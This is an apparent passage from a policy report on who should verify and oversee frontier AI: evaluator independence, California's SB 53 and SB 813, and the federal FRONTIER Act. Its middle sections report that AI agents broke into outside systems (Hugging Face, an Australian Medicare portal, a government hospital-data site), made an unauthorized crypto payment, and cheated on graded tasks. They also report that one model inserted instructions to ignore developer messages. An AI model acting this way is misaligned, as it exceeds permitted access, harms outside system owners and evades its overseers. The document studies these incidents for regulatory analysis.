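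METR and Apollo Research have opposite policies on payment. METR relies mainly on donations. It takes no funding from AI companies and no gifts from employees of frontier developers, but it accepts free use of the companies' models. Apollo generally charges its clients the market rate, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses any payment that depends on its findings, and it keeps staff with a financial interest in a company away from that company's evaluation.

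METR's policy removes the temptation to please a paying client, but METR still needs companies to give it access. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers take part voluntarily and usually negotiate the terms in confidential contracts. An evaluator that wants to test a company's next model may therefore hesitate to publish damaging findings about the current one.

METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in illustrates the problem of independence. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI found evidence on July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI then invited outside investigators. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises.

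METR took no fee for its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), but it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. It had more than a thousand very long transcripts to read and delegated much of the work to AI agents, which it described as often unreliable. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, points out that the inquiry used a model from the same family as one involved in the attack.

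OpenAI decided which dates the inquiry would cover, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were out of scope. It could redact any non-public information, and it allowed METR to publish only thirty quotations from the agents' reasoning, although METR's private report contained more than a hundred. METR kept the right to say whether the redactions were important. It reported that, apart from the redactions it described, OpenAI had removed nothing that mattered to METR's conclusions. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and gave them more data after they pointed out gaps.

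METR disclosed in a footnote that it had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. It wrote that this worry "impacted judgment calls" about drafting, editing and redactions, though it stood by its findings. The admission is to METR's credit, and it shows that an evaluator can feel pressure to be gentle even when it isn't paid. A reader commenting on the copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* posted on the forum LessWrong blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, by law if necessary.

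The terms were still better than those METR had for its early work. METR explained in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that nobody should say it had "audited" OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude, because confidentiality agreements gave it no right to tell outsiders what it had found. But the improvement has depended on the companies' goodwill, which they could withdraw.

Hadfield, who helped develop the idea of regulatory markets, thinks licensing would make evaluators more secure. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), she writes that METR, Apollo and Transluce "survive on whatever access they can negotiate." She expects licensed verification to attract investment and talent to a field that badly needs both. That seems likely, and a legal right of access would also protect verifiers from retaliation. But if developers still chose their verifiers,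 a larger industry could resemble Gujarat's audit industry.

Even a verifier with no reason to please the developer may not be able to tell when the developer is hiding something. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them at the lower levels, but could rule out any serious deception at the highest. Current practice reaches only the first level, and the top two are not yet technically feasible.

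### Fees, staff and assignment

The enacted SB 813 lets an IVO charge the company it assesses market rates, but it prohibits any fee that depends on the result. In Gujarat, this rule would have stopped factories from paying only for favorable reports, but not from hiring a different auditor the following year. An auditor's expectation of future work isn't written into any contract, so a ban on contract terms can't remove it. The ban would also permit free computing credits like METR's, as long as the developer provided them regardless of the findings.

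The state must also consider whether an IVO is free of its client's control and has "no operational or management dependence" on that client. The Government Operations Agency will have to decide how strictly to interpret this when it writes the criteria. A strict interpretation might exclude an evaluator that needs a developer's own models and computing power to do its analysis, as METR did, while a loose one would add little to the ban on fees that depend on the results.

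These rules are a clear improvement on the March 2025 text, which would have had each applicant audit its own independence. The agency's procedures must also allow an IVO to be suspended for a conflict of interest or conduct that casts doubt on its integrity. But the law doesn't require anyone to repeat a sample of an IVO's tests, so the agency may not find out about such conduct unless someone complains.

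An auditor who owns shares in a developer, or hopes to work there, has a personal reason to go easy on it. Legislators could require auditors to sell such shares. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. These rules are sensible, but they would shrink an already small pool of qualified auditors, because developers employ many of the people who understand frontier models. The Gujarat trial suggests that such rules matter less than who chooses the auditor and whether audits are rechecked, since the same firms were honest under one system and dishonest under the other.

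Few AI proposals go as far as the Gujarat reform. ARI's plan comes closest, because the government would eventually assign one of each developer's two private verifiers and would continue its own examinations. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* reports that Anthropic's June 2026 framework called for pooled funding and safeguards against shopping for lenient evaluators. Brundage and colleagues list several possible funding sources, including an industry levy, but recommend only further research because there is so little evidence on how well these sources work.

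The money should not be hard to raise. A 0.1 percent levy on a company with $500 million in revenue, SB 53's threshold for a large developer, would raise $500,000 a year, more than the value of the credits METR used.

Random assignment would be harder for AI than it was in Gujarat, because AI evaluators specialize. Apollo concentrates on deception and SecureBio on biological risks. If only one verifier is good at testing for a particular danger, that testing can't be assigned at random. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, and all of them could take the same standard measurements.

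Rechecks also depend on agreed methods. Two engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar results, but two honest teams testing the same AI model might not. Hadfield acknowledges that nobody can yet say when a model has been tested enough to count as safe. So it would be unfair to base a verifier's pay on whether a second team agreed with its overall judgment. A government team could still rerun some of the tests and compare the verifier's report with its raw data. This would catch invented or suppressed results, the main problem in Gujarat, but not poor judgment about which tests to run.

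### Would the government shut down a dominant verifier?

Ball relies mainly on the threat that a negligent regulator will lose its license and all of its clients will lose their legal protection. Under Gujarat's rules, an auditor that cheated for one factory could similarly lose its certificate and have its other reports voided. False reports were still common because the board hardly checked them. Ball's commission would at least audit its regulators periodically, and how well the threat worked would depend largely on how thorough those audits were.

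Suppose a verifier has a license worth $100 million and would lose $10 million in fees by reporting a serious problem at one developer. If hiding the problem carries a 5 percent chance of losing the license, the expected loss is $5 million, so the verifier is better off financially hiding it. If frequent rechecks raise that chance to 20 percent, the expected loss rises to $20 million, which is more than the verifier would lose by reporting the problem.

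Suppose every leading developer uses this verifier. The government still has a 20 percent chance of catching the cover-up, but it is so worried about disrupting the industry that it would revoke the license in only one case out of four. The chance of losing the license falls back to 5 percent. A dominant verifier has more to lose, but even if its license were worth $150 million, the expected loss would be only $7.5 million, and the cover-up would be profitable again.

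The government's reluctance would be understandable, because the developers would need a new verifier quickly and, with only a few hundred specialists available, there might be no other verifier with enough staff. Accounting offers a discouraging precedent. After Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 over its work for Enron, four large firms were left to audit most big American companies. In 2005 federal prosecutors agreed to defer the prosecution of one of them, KPMG, over illegal tax shelters, and many observers thought the prosecutors were afraid of leaving only three firms.

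A government that assigned verifiers to developers could threaten careless verifiers more credibly, because it could give them fewer assignments while other verifiers hired more staff. Under Ball's plan, developers choose their verifiers and may prefer to keep a lenient one.

The enacted SB 813 avoids most of this dilemma. An IVO's clients get no special legal protection, so they would lose little if the state ended the IVO's designation. The state can therefore end a designation more freely, but the IVO also has less to fear, because it could keep selling audits without one.

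Fathom itself now doubts that competition among verifiers suits the most dangerous risks. It wants verification to be compulsory for risks such as biological weapons and loss of control, and it accepts that a competitive market "fits the voluntary tier more naturally." It leaves open whether there should be a single verifier. A single verifier would have no competitors offering looser standards, but the government would find it even harder to shut down.

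### Fathom's own interest

Fathom, SB 813's sponsor, considered itself one of the few organizations that could qualify as an MRO, and the Senate analysts described it as "an entity with hopes of becoming an MRO." The three advocacy groups that attacked the bill's liability shield wrote that perhaps no American organization except Fathom could meet the requirements.

This interest justifies scrutiny of the March 2025 text, which required the Attorney General to designate at least one MRO. That requirement, the self-audit of independence and the ban on changing an applicant's plan would have helped any early applicant, including Fathom, but they don't prove that Fathom designed the bill for that purpose. McNerney agreed in April 2025 to add conflict-of-interest rules, including reports on each MRO's directors, donors and revenue from certification.

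Fathom does not appear to have responded directly to the concern that it was helping to design a market it hoped to enter. It does describe itself as a nonprofit supported by philanthropists, and it takes no donations from corporations, including frontier developers. This is a good answer to anyone who suspects that AI companies control it today. But the policy covers only donations, and SB 813 allows an IVO to charge fees to the developers it assesses, so Fathom could still take their money if it became one.

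Fathom has also opposed arrangements that would give verifiers easy business. It criticized an OpenAI proposal because it would let developers hire their own auditors without government licensing or rules on financial independence. But Fathom still promotes laws that would create demand for verifiers, including the federal FRONTIER Act, which it welcomed in 2026.

Many of the people who know most about AI auditing have a similar interest. *Frontier AI Auditing* has coauthors from Fathom, METR and Apollo, and Ball is also a coauthor, although the paper notes that not every author endorses all of it. It recommends more of the work that their organizations do or hope to do. It also describes the dangers of letting clients pay for that work, in more detail than most of the bills' opponents have. Legislators could bar a bill's sponsor from applying for a license for several years, but so few organizations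 are qualified that this might exclude one of the best candidates.

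## Do disclosure laws reveal enough?

Under transparency-only rules, developers report on themselves, so the rules don't depend on finding an honest verifier. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and that year's events are a test of how much such a law reveals.

### What developers publish

SB 53 requires little in the transparency report that accompanies a new model. Every frontier developer must give its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on those uses. Large developers must also say how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risk. A developer can put all of this in a system card, the safety report that companies commonly publish with a new model.

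OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework on May 28, 2026, to explain how its practices fit SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI's approach is still based on its older Preparedness Framework, which includes practices that go beyond what the law requires.

OpenAI's two documents make it harder to tell which promises California can enforce. SB 53 penalizes a large developer that breaks "its own frontier AI framework," and OpenAI could argue that this means only the document it wrote for regulators. But the act defines a framework broadly, as a developer's documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, so a court might well count both.

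Researchers who rely on these publications have found them short on detail. For *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, METR had an AI agent search public documents for cases in which AI agents had misbehaved, and kept the 24 with enough detail to assess. Even these accounts often contained very limited information, which made the incidents harder to grade. Anthropic's system cards supplied 21 of the cases and an OpenAI blog post supplied the other three. That split reflects how much each company publishes, and a company that published nothing would have no cases at all, so the counts don't show whose models behave worse.

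The public knows even less about what developers tell the state in confidence. The first anonymized summary of incident reports is not due until 2027, when the Attorney General must also start reporting yearly on employees' warnings. Both reports must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security, and so few companies are covered that almost any detail could identify one. As a result, the reports may contain little more than totals.

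### A complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent allegation that a developer had violated SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman called it the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks but applied its strongest cybersecurity safeguards as a precaution.

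The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. According to Fortune (2026), the framework calls for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these in place before the release. OpenAI answered that the group had misread the framework, and that the extra safeguards apply only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report released with the model.

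SB 53 excuses a false statement about a framework if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, but the act has no such exception for failing to follow the framework. If a court decided that OpenAI's framework required the safeguards, the company could owe a penalty even though it sincerely believed otherwise. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. Legislators could adopt the same rule for frameworks, which would give developers a reason to write them clearly.

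The Midas Project can't take the question to court, because only the Attorney General can sue. But the group could compare the release with OpenAI's promise and make a specific accusation only because OpenAI had published its thresholds and announced which one the model had reached.

### The Medicare breach

A more serious test came from Australia. Early on June 19, 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of messages released by the Australian government, reports that the agent failed to obtain non-public data from a national health institute. The agent then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance program Medicare, and retrieved both public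 and non-public data.

The agent had found a way to run commands on the portal's server without a password. It read some of the server's internal files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or other personal information. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls the breach the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

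OpenAI's security team reviewed billions of past training and evaluation runs and had recorded the breach by August 12, 54 days after it happened. OpenAI emailed Services Australia 29 days later, on September 10, at an address meant for tips from the public. The agency noticed the email the next day and confirmed the vulnerability on September 15, but the prime minister's office did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email. The government therefore caused part of the delay. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, nonetheless complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

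SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident. The table applies each to the breach, assuming the agent's model used enough computing power for the law to cover it.

| Reportable incident under SB 53 | Does the Medicare breach qualify? |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, and this leads to death or injury | No. The agent entered another organization's server, and OpenAI's weights were not involved. |
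| A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm | No. The harm was far below 50 casualties or $1 billion of property damage. |
| A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury | No. OpenAI arguably lost control of the agent, but nobody was hurt. |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | Probably not. The agent defeated the portal's controls, and OpenAI's email to the agency describes no deception of OpenAI itself. |

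So SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report the breach to anyone. Even if it had, OpenAI would have had 15 days from discovering the breach to report it. Counted from August 12, that deadline would have fallen on August 27, two weeks before OpenAI emailed Services Australia.

That report would also have gone confidentially to California's Office of Emergency Services. The office may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but the act doesn't mention foreign governments or the owner of a hacked system. The 24-hour rule would not have applied, because nobody was in physical danger. OpenAI could have complied fully with the law while Services Australia remained unaware of the hole in its server.

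A shorter deadline would fix only part of this. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. But a developer can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, and the longest delay in this case came before OpenAI noticed anything. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they identify critical safety incidents, but doesn't require them to monitor their models in any particular way.

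OpenAI wants California to close this gap. In August 2026, after its models attacked Hugging Face, it asked the state to require monitoring during training and evaluation for incidents such as breaking into computers or reaching confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity rules throughout development. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) points out in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier.

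Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could become a "moat" that protects OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he accepted that the protections might be necessary. OpenAI says its own new safeguards have brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" and need significant computing power. But if the duty applied only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, most of the startups Kimura is worried about would be exempt.

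The proposal poses a different problem for people who favor disclosure because it leaves technical choices to companies. Requiring monitoring would mean prescribing how developers run part of their research, but requiring only reports would reward the company that looks least carefully.

### The incidents OpenAI chose to publish

OpenAI started reporting such incidents regularly only after the press had exposed some of them. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that the company admitted its role in an incident in which AI agents had filled a German wiki. Reuters had reported that OpenAI's leaders knew about it for weeks and said nothing. The European code that OpenAI had signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but the wiki incident did not clearly fit either category. European rules cover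 a wider range of harms than SB 53 does, so broad coverage alone doesn't settle what counts as an incident.

On September 16 OpenAI released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* along with six reports. Misalignment here means that a model acts in ways its developer did not authorize and would not have wanted. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that any employee can flag a case, and that safety and alignment teams decide how much investigation it needs. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases involving third parties take longer.

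The Medicare breach would have gone on this slower track. Announcing a security hole before the owner has repaired it would help criminals, so OpenAI has a good reason to delay the public announcement, but that reason doesn't extend to telling the owner. A law could let a developer wait to publish and still require it to warn the owner privately within a few days.

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 incidents by mid-October, most of them from May or June. The latest four all dated from June, but OpenAI did not learn of three of them until August or September. In one, a model used a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and made an unauthorized payment, having reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned." In another, a model bypassed the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years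 of hospital bed data.

The hospital case shows what detailed reports can add. A second AI model graded the first one's work and did not consistently mark the unauthorized access as a problem. That matters because a model repeats behavior that earns good grades. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has suggested that rewards for successful cheating in earlier training contributed to the attack on Hugging Face. Other developers also use automated graders, so they could learn from such a report. OpenAI says it has since improved its grading, cut off models' access to the live internet during training and evaluation, and extended its monitoring to all of this activity.

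SB 53 would probably have required few or none of these reports. The case that came closest to requiring one may be that of an unreleased model in OpenAI's Astra family, which included instructions to ignore developer messages in summaries of its own work. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. Even if this amounted to deceiving the developer, the law would require a report only if the behavior showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer makes that judgment first, and outsiders may never learn that the question arose.

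Ball reasonably worried that a broader definition would produce a flood of reports. METR judged more than 100 solutions by AI models to be cheating, and a duty to report every such case would bury the important ones. But the definition could safely be widened to cover any case in which a model enters, changes or spends from an outsider's system without permission. That would include the Medicare breach and the cryptocurrency payment but exclude cases where a model only cheats on a test.

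Voluntary reports are limited because OpenAI chooses what to publish and can stop at any time. It did not name the government whose website lost the hospital data and did not immediately answer Forlini's question about it. An employee who thinks the company should disclose an incident can appeal to senior leadership, but the procedure involves no one outside the company. OpenAI's Kai Chen told Fried and Sabin that the company was acting voluntarily because no industry-wide standards exist, and that it hoped the reports would inform future regulation.

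SB 53 gives such reports a little legal backing, because its ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk isn't limited to the documents the act requires. A large developer that published a misleading account of a dangerous incident could face a penalty even though it had no duty to publish one. But the ban covers only catastrophic risk from frontier models, so it would not apply to a misleading report about most of the incidents on OpenAI's list.

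### Frontier models below the computing threshold

The most basic gap in SB 53 may be that it covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year used fewer, including some that advanced the frontier.

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later training as well as the initial run. A developer that uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations for initial training and 4 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning reaches 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the act covers the model. If the developer used only 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, the total would be 9 × 10²⁵ and the act would not cover it. If Kaplan's figures include all later training, most of the Claude models released in 2026 are not frontier models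 under California law.

SB 53 requires nothing of Anthropic unless it has ever started training a model above the threshold. Kaplan's "most" allows for such a model. If one exists, Anthropic must publish a framework, but it could still release a leading model below the threshold without covering it in the framework or in any report to the public or the state.

The public has probably not lost much information so far, because Anthropic publishes system cards anyway, and most of the public incidents that METR collected came from those cards. But SB 53 would not stop Anthropic from publishing less about models below the threshold.

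Outsiders also can't easily tell which models are covered. SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish how much computing power they use in training, and Kaplan wrote that public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high. So a journalist or watchdog group that thinks a transparency report is missing may be unable to show that the law required one. A simple amendment could require large AI companies to state whether each new model is above the law's computing threshold.

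Legislators created some of this problem in the last weeks before SB 53 passed. According to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, they excluded models below the computing threshold and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered. That power might have let the state respond to Kaplan's statement within months, but now any change requires another bill. The Department of Technology, which recommends updates, has to consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered, which is a good reason to look beyond computing power.

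Kaplan's statement strongly supports the entity-based rules that Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, because leading models seem to have fallen below the threshold within a year of SB 53 taking effect. A test based on research spending would almost certainly cover Anthropic, however little computing power any one model used. It would also be easier to check, since large companies already keep audited accounts. But someone would have to decide which spending counts as frontier research.

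California could make a smaller change by extending the duties of large frontier developers to all their general-purpose models. SB 53's whistleblower chapter already lets covered employees warn of catastrophic risk from a model of any size. A company that kept every model below the threshold would still be exempt, so the definition of a frontier developer would have to change too. The extension would also require paperwork for many harmless models unless legislators limited it to models with significant new capabilities.

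The European Union's thresholds are lower, and its officials can designate a smaller model if it poses a systemic risk, according to CSIS. This would cover an efficient but dangerous model from any company, including one that spends too little to fall under an entity-based rule. But it gives officials discretion over individual models, which people who distrust regulators would like less than a fixed spending test.

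### Whether a framework is good enough

Even with better definitions, readers still could not judge whether a company's precautions are adequate. SB 53 sets no minimum standard for a framework, so a complete and honest document can describe weak precautions. A company might write that it monitors its agents during training, but outsiders could not tell how much the monitoring misses.

OpenAI may not have known either. It told Fried and Sabin that the 2026 incidents happened partly because it lacked enough security controls to catch them, and partly because its models had advanced faster than it expected. Many security experts thought basic controls could have prevented many of the incidents. These weaknesses became clear after the agents had reached other people's computers.

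Outsiders also can't tell from a framework whether the company follows it. The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex concerned a safeguard that outsiders thought they could see was missing. They would be much less likely to notice that a company had skipped an internal review or ignored a test result. Employees can report that kind of violation, and auditors might find it. But SB 53 lost its audit requirement, and CSIS found that New York's legislators removed a similar one from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition.

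Defenders of disclosure reply that publishing is valuable even if nobody can verify everything, because it publicly commits the company. Once a large developer has published a framework, the Attorney General can enforce it, and customers and journalists can quote it. The Medicare breach shows how strong public pressure can be. In late September, OpenAI apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), admitted it should have handled its response better, and promised to help Australia develop ways for developers and governments to disclose such incidents. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI also committed money to improve cyber defenses and set up a local response task force.

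Defenders also argue that disclosure gives legislators evidence for later rules. Information Age reports that the breach strengthened the Australian government's case for an AI safety law, which it plans to introduce in 2027. CSIS similarly describes state laws as experiments that Congress can learn from. This argument appeals to people who want light regulation now but expect AGI soon, because they can support stricter rules later if the evidence justifies them.

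Both arguments are right about what happens once the facts are public, but SB 53 made few of the facts in these cases public. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in its own review and was probably free under California law to keep it secret. Most of what the public knows about the delay comes from messages that an Australian minister released at a senator's request. A law would have done much more if it counted intrusions into outside systems as incidents, required prompt warnings to the owners of those systems and covered every leading model. It would still not require anyone to approve a release.

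It would also leave the developer to decide what to do about a danger. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that its upcoming Astra model had reached a critical safety threshold because it might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. OpenAI chose to pause some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls, but SB 53 could not have required the pause.

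## Who should oversee frontier AI: states, Washington or private auditors?

California could amend SB 53 to cover more models and more kinds of incident, but Congress may prevent it. Many AI companies and many conservatives want preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. Supporters of the state laws won't give them up without concessions, so much of the federal debate is about what federal law should require of developers in exchange for preemption.

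### Preemption with nothing in return

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to halt state AI regulation for ten years by adding a moratorium to a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* explains that the moratorium would have eliminated nearly all state laws aimed at AI and put nothing in their place. LawAI expected that any later attempt would have a realistic chance only if it included substantive federal rules.

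President Trump then tried to act without Congress. In a December 2025 executive order, he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. But a president can't repeal a state law, and judges will strike one down only if it conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. In March 2026 the White House released a legislative framework and asked Congress to preempt state laws.

### The Great American AI Act

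In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would pair a three-year suspension of state laws on AI development with federal duties for frontier developers.

Many of those duties resemble SB 53's. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, a developer with yearly revenue above $500 million would have to publish a frontier AI framework and follow it. Frontier developers would also have to publish a report with each new model. The deadlines for reporting critical safety incidents match California's, but the penalties are much heavier, at up to $1 million a day.

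The draft also includes the outside audits that California's legislators removed from SB 53. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that already tests some models with developers' cooperation, would license expert auditors called IVOs, the term SB 813 also uses. Each large developer would have to hire an IVO to check whether the developer followed its framework and whether the framework kept catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the audits would be twice a year.

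CAISI would get authority to spend $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. CAISI could also collect fees from IVOs and large developers, and pay technical experts more than the normal government scale. The fees partly address Ball's worry that Congress would underfund an AI regulator.

The draft protects IVOs, but not developers, from lawsuits over models the IVOs have audited. It preserves common law remedies, so the hospital in the worm example could still sue the developer for negligence. Employees and contractors who report a violation of federal AI law could win reinstatement and twice their lost pay. Senator Grassley's bill would cover reports of dangers that break no law, but the sponsors' summary does not mention such reports.

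In return, states could not enforce laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models, though they could still regulate how people use AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) cites a document from Trahan's office that says the draft would displace a California law requiring developers to summarize their training data. The document also says the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized," but Roll Call notes that the draft does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

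### Who objected to the draft

Brad Carson, the president of ARI, told Roll Call that preemption would be a "generational mistake" because it would turn the current minimum into a maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but thought it offered too little to justify overriding the states.

People who expect AGI within years should take Carson's objection seriously, even though three years is much less than a generation, because the suspension could last for most of the period they worry about. If federal rules proved too weak in the first year, states could not add to them for another two.

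The draft would also override more state regulation than it replaces with federal rules. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the draft's requirements fall mainly on frontier developers. Its preemption clause, however, covers any state law aimed at the development of AI models, so smaller developers would be freed from state duties while taking on few federal ones. ARI argues that a federal law should preempt state law only if it meets minimum conditions for safety, and that even then it should preempt very little.

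House Democrats' commission on AI rejected the draft within hours. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reports that many observers thought it was unlikely to pass, partly because some companies opposed it too. Other supporters of light regulation saw a benefit in having any federal statute. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* argues that without one, neither governments nor developers can be sure how to manage advanced systems.

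### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan turned the draft's frontier provisions into a bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), on July 23, 2026. The bill drops the whistleblower protections and sorts developers into three groups.

| Group | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report with each new model, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
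| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over 36 months | Publish and follow a framework, hire an outside auditor every year, and register with the Commerce Department |
| Very large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over 36 months | Hire a licensed IVO for continuing assessment, with a report at least every six months |

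Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and cosponsor, said the bill recognizes that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way," according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The yearly audit checks only whether a company follows its own framework, while the IVO also judges whether the framework is good enough.

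The FRONTIER Act fills several gaps in SB 53. It covers a model that gives significant help with a cyber weapon, so it would probably apply to a worm that did $2 billion of damage, even if a criminal directed the work. Theft of model weights and loss of control count as incidents even if nobody is hurt. The bill doesn't define loss of control, but if the Medicare breach qualified and the agent's model was above the computing threshold, OpenAI would have had to report the breach by about August 15, almost four weeks before it told Services Australia. But the report would have gone to the Commerce Department, which would have had no duty to warn Australia.

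The spending tests resemble the entity-based regulation that Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed, but they apply only after a company passes the computing threshold. A developer could spend $20 billion and have no duties under the bill if it kept every model below 10²⁶ operations. This is a serious flaw, because Anthropic has said that most of its 2026 models used less computing power than that. The Commerce Department couldn't fix it, because the bill lets officials raise the thresholds but not lower them.

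The revenue test leaves the same gap as the one in SB 53. Safe Superintelligence, which has no products, would not need a framework or an auditor no matter how much it spent.

### What an IVO would have to decide

Under the bill, IVOs would judge whether a developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation." The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the size and probability of both.

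Suppose a model has expected benefits of $50 billion and a 0.1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is $1 billion, so the model easily passes. A $10 million safeguard that halved the risk would reduce the expected loss by $500 million, and a developer that omitted it would be negligent under Learned Hand's formula. But the bill's definition doesn't require the safeguard, because the benefits already outweigh the risk.

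The definition could therefore excuse a developer of a very useful model from taking cheap precautions. It also allows benefits to one group to justify risks to another. The Commerce Department could require more through its minimum standards for frameworks. The developer would also still face negligence suits, but suits deter little when no company could pay the damages.

The bill's rules for IVOs are better designed. The department would have to revoke an IVO's license if models the IVO had verified fell short, unless the IVO had reported the problem, recommended an adequate fix, and been ignored. This would give IVOs a good reason to report problems. The IVO would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes before officials saw it.

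The department could also order a new assessment to check an IVO's findings, much as engineers repeated auditors' readings in the Gujarat trial. Unlike in Gujarat, these rechecks would be optional, and developers would still choose and pay their own IVOs. The bill doesn't itself require developers to follow an IVO's recommendations. A developer must say how it will respond to them, and the IVO must state whether that response is enough.

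IVOs would get the kind of legal protection that Ball's 2025 framework offered developers. Victims of a catastrophe could sue an IVO only for willful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury. If an IVO deliberately ignored weak safeguards and a cyberattack then did $2 billion of damage without hurting anyone, the victims of the attack could not recover anything from the IVO. Some protection is reasonable, because a small nonprofit could never insure itself against catastrophes. But an IVO that lies doesn't deserve it, and the bill would be better if the exception also covered property damage.

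### What would remain for the states

The FRONTIER Act would preempt state rules for developers on outside audits, incident reports, and disclosure about catastrophic risk. This preemption is narrower than the June draft's, but it would never expire. States could still protect children, set rules for their own use of AI, and regulate businesses that deploy it.

The bill would displace much of what SB 53 requires, though its wording would let California make the same argument about "new" obligations as it could under Ball's draft statute. SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably survive because they concern none of the three subjects, but California employees would gain little from the right to report a violation if the state could no longer enforce the duty that was violated. SB 813 would probably survive too, because it requires nothing of developers.

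State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and sue developers for breaking the federal rules. This would protect against a federal administration that declines to enforce the law. But a state could not start a case over violations that the US Attorney General was already suing over, and an existing state case would have to pause. An administration friendly to a developer could therefore delay state cases by suing first and pursuing its own suit slowly.

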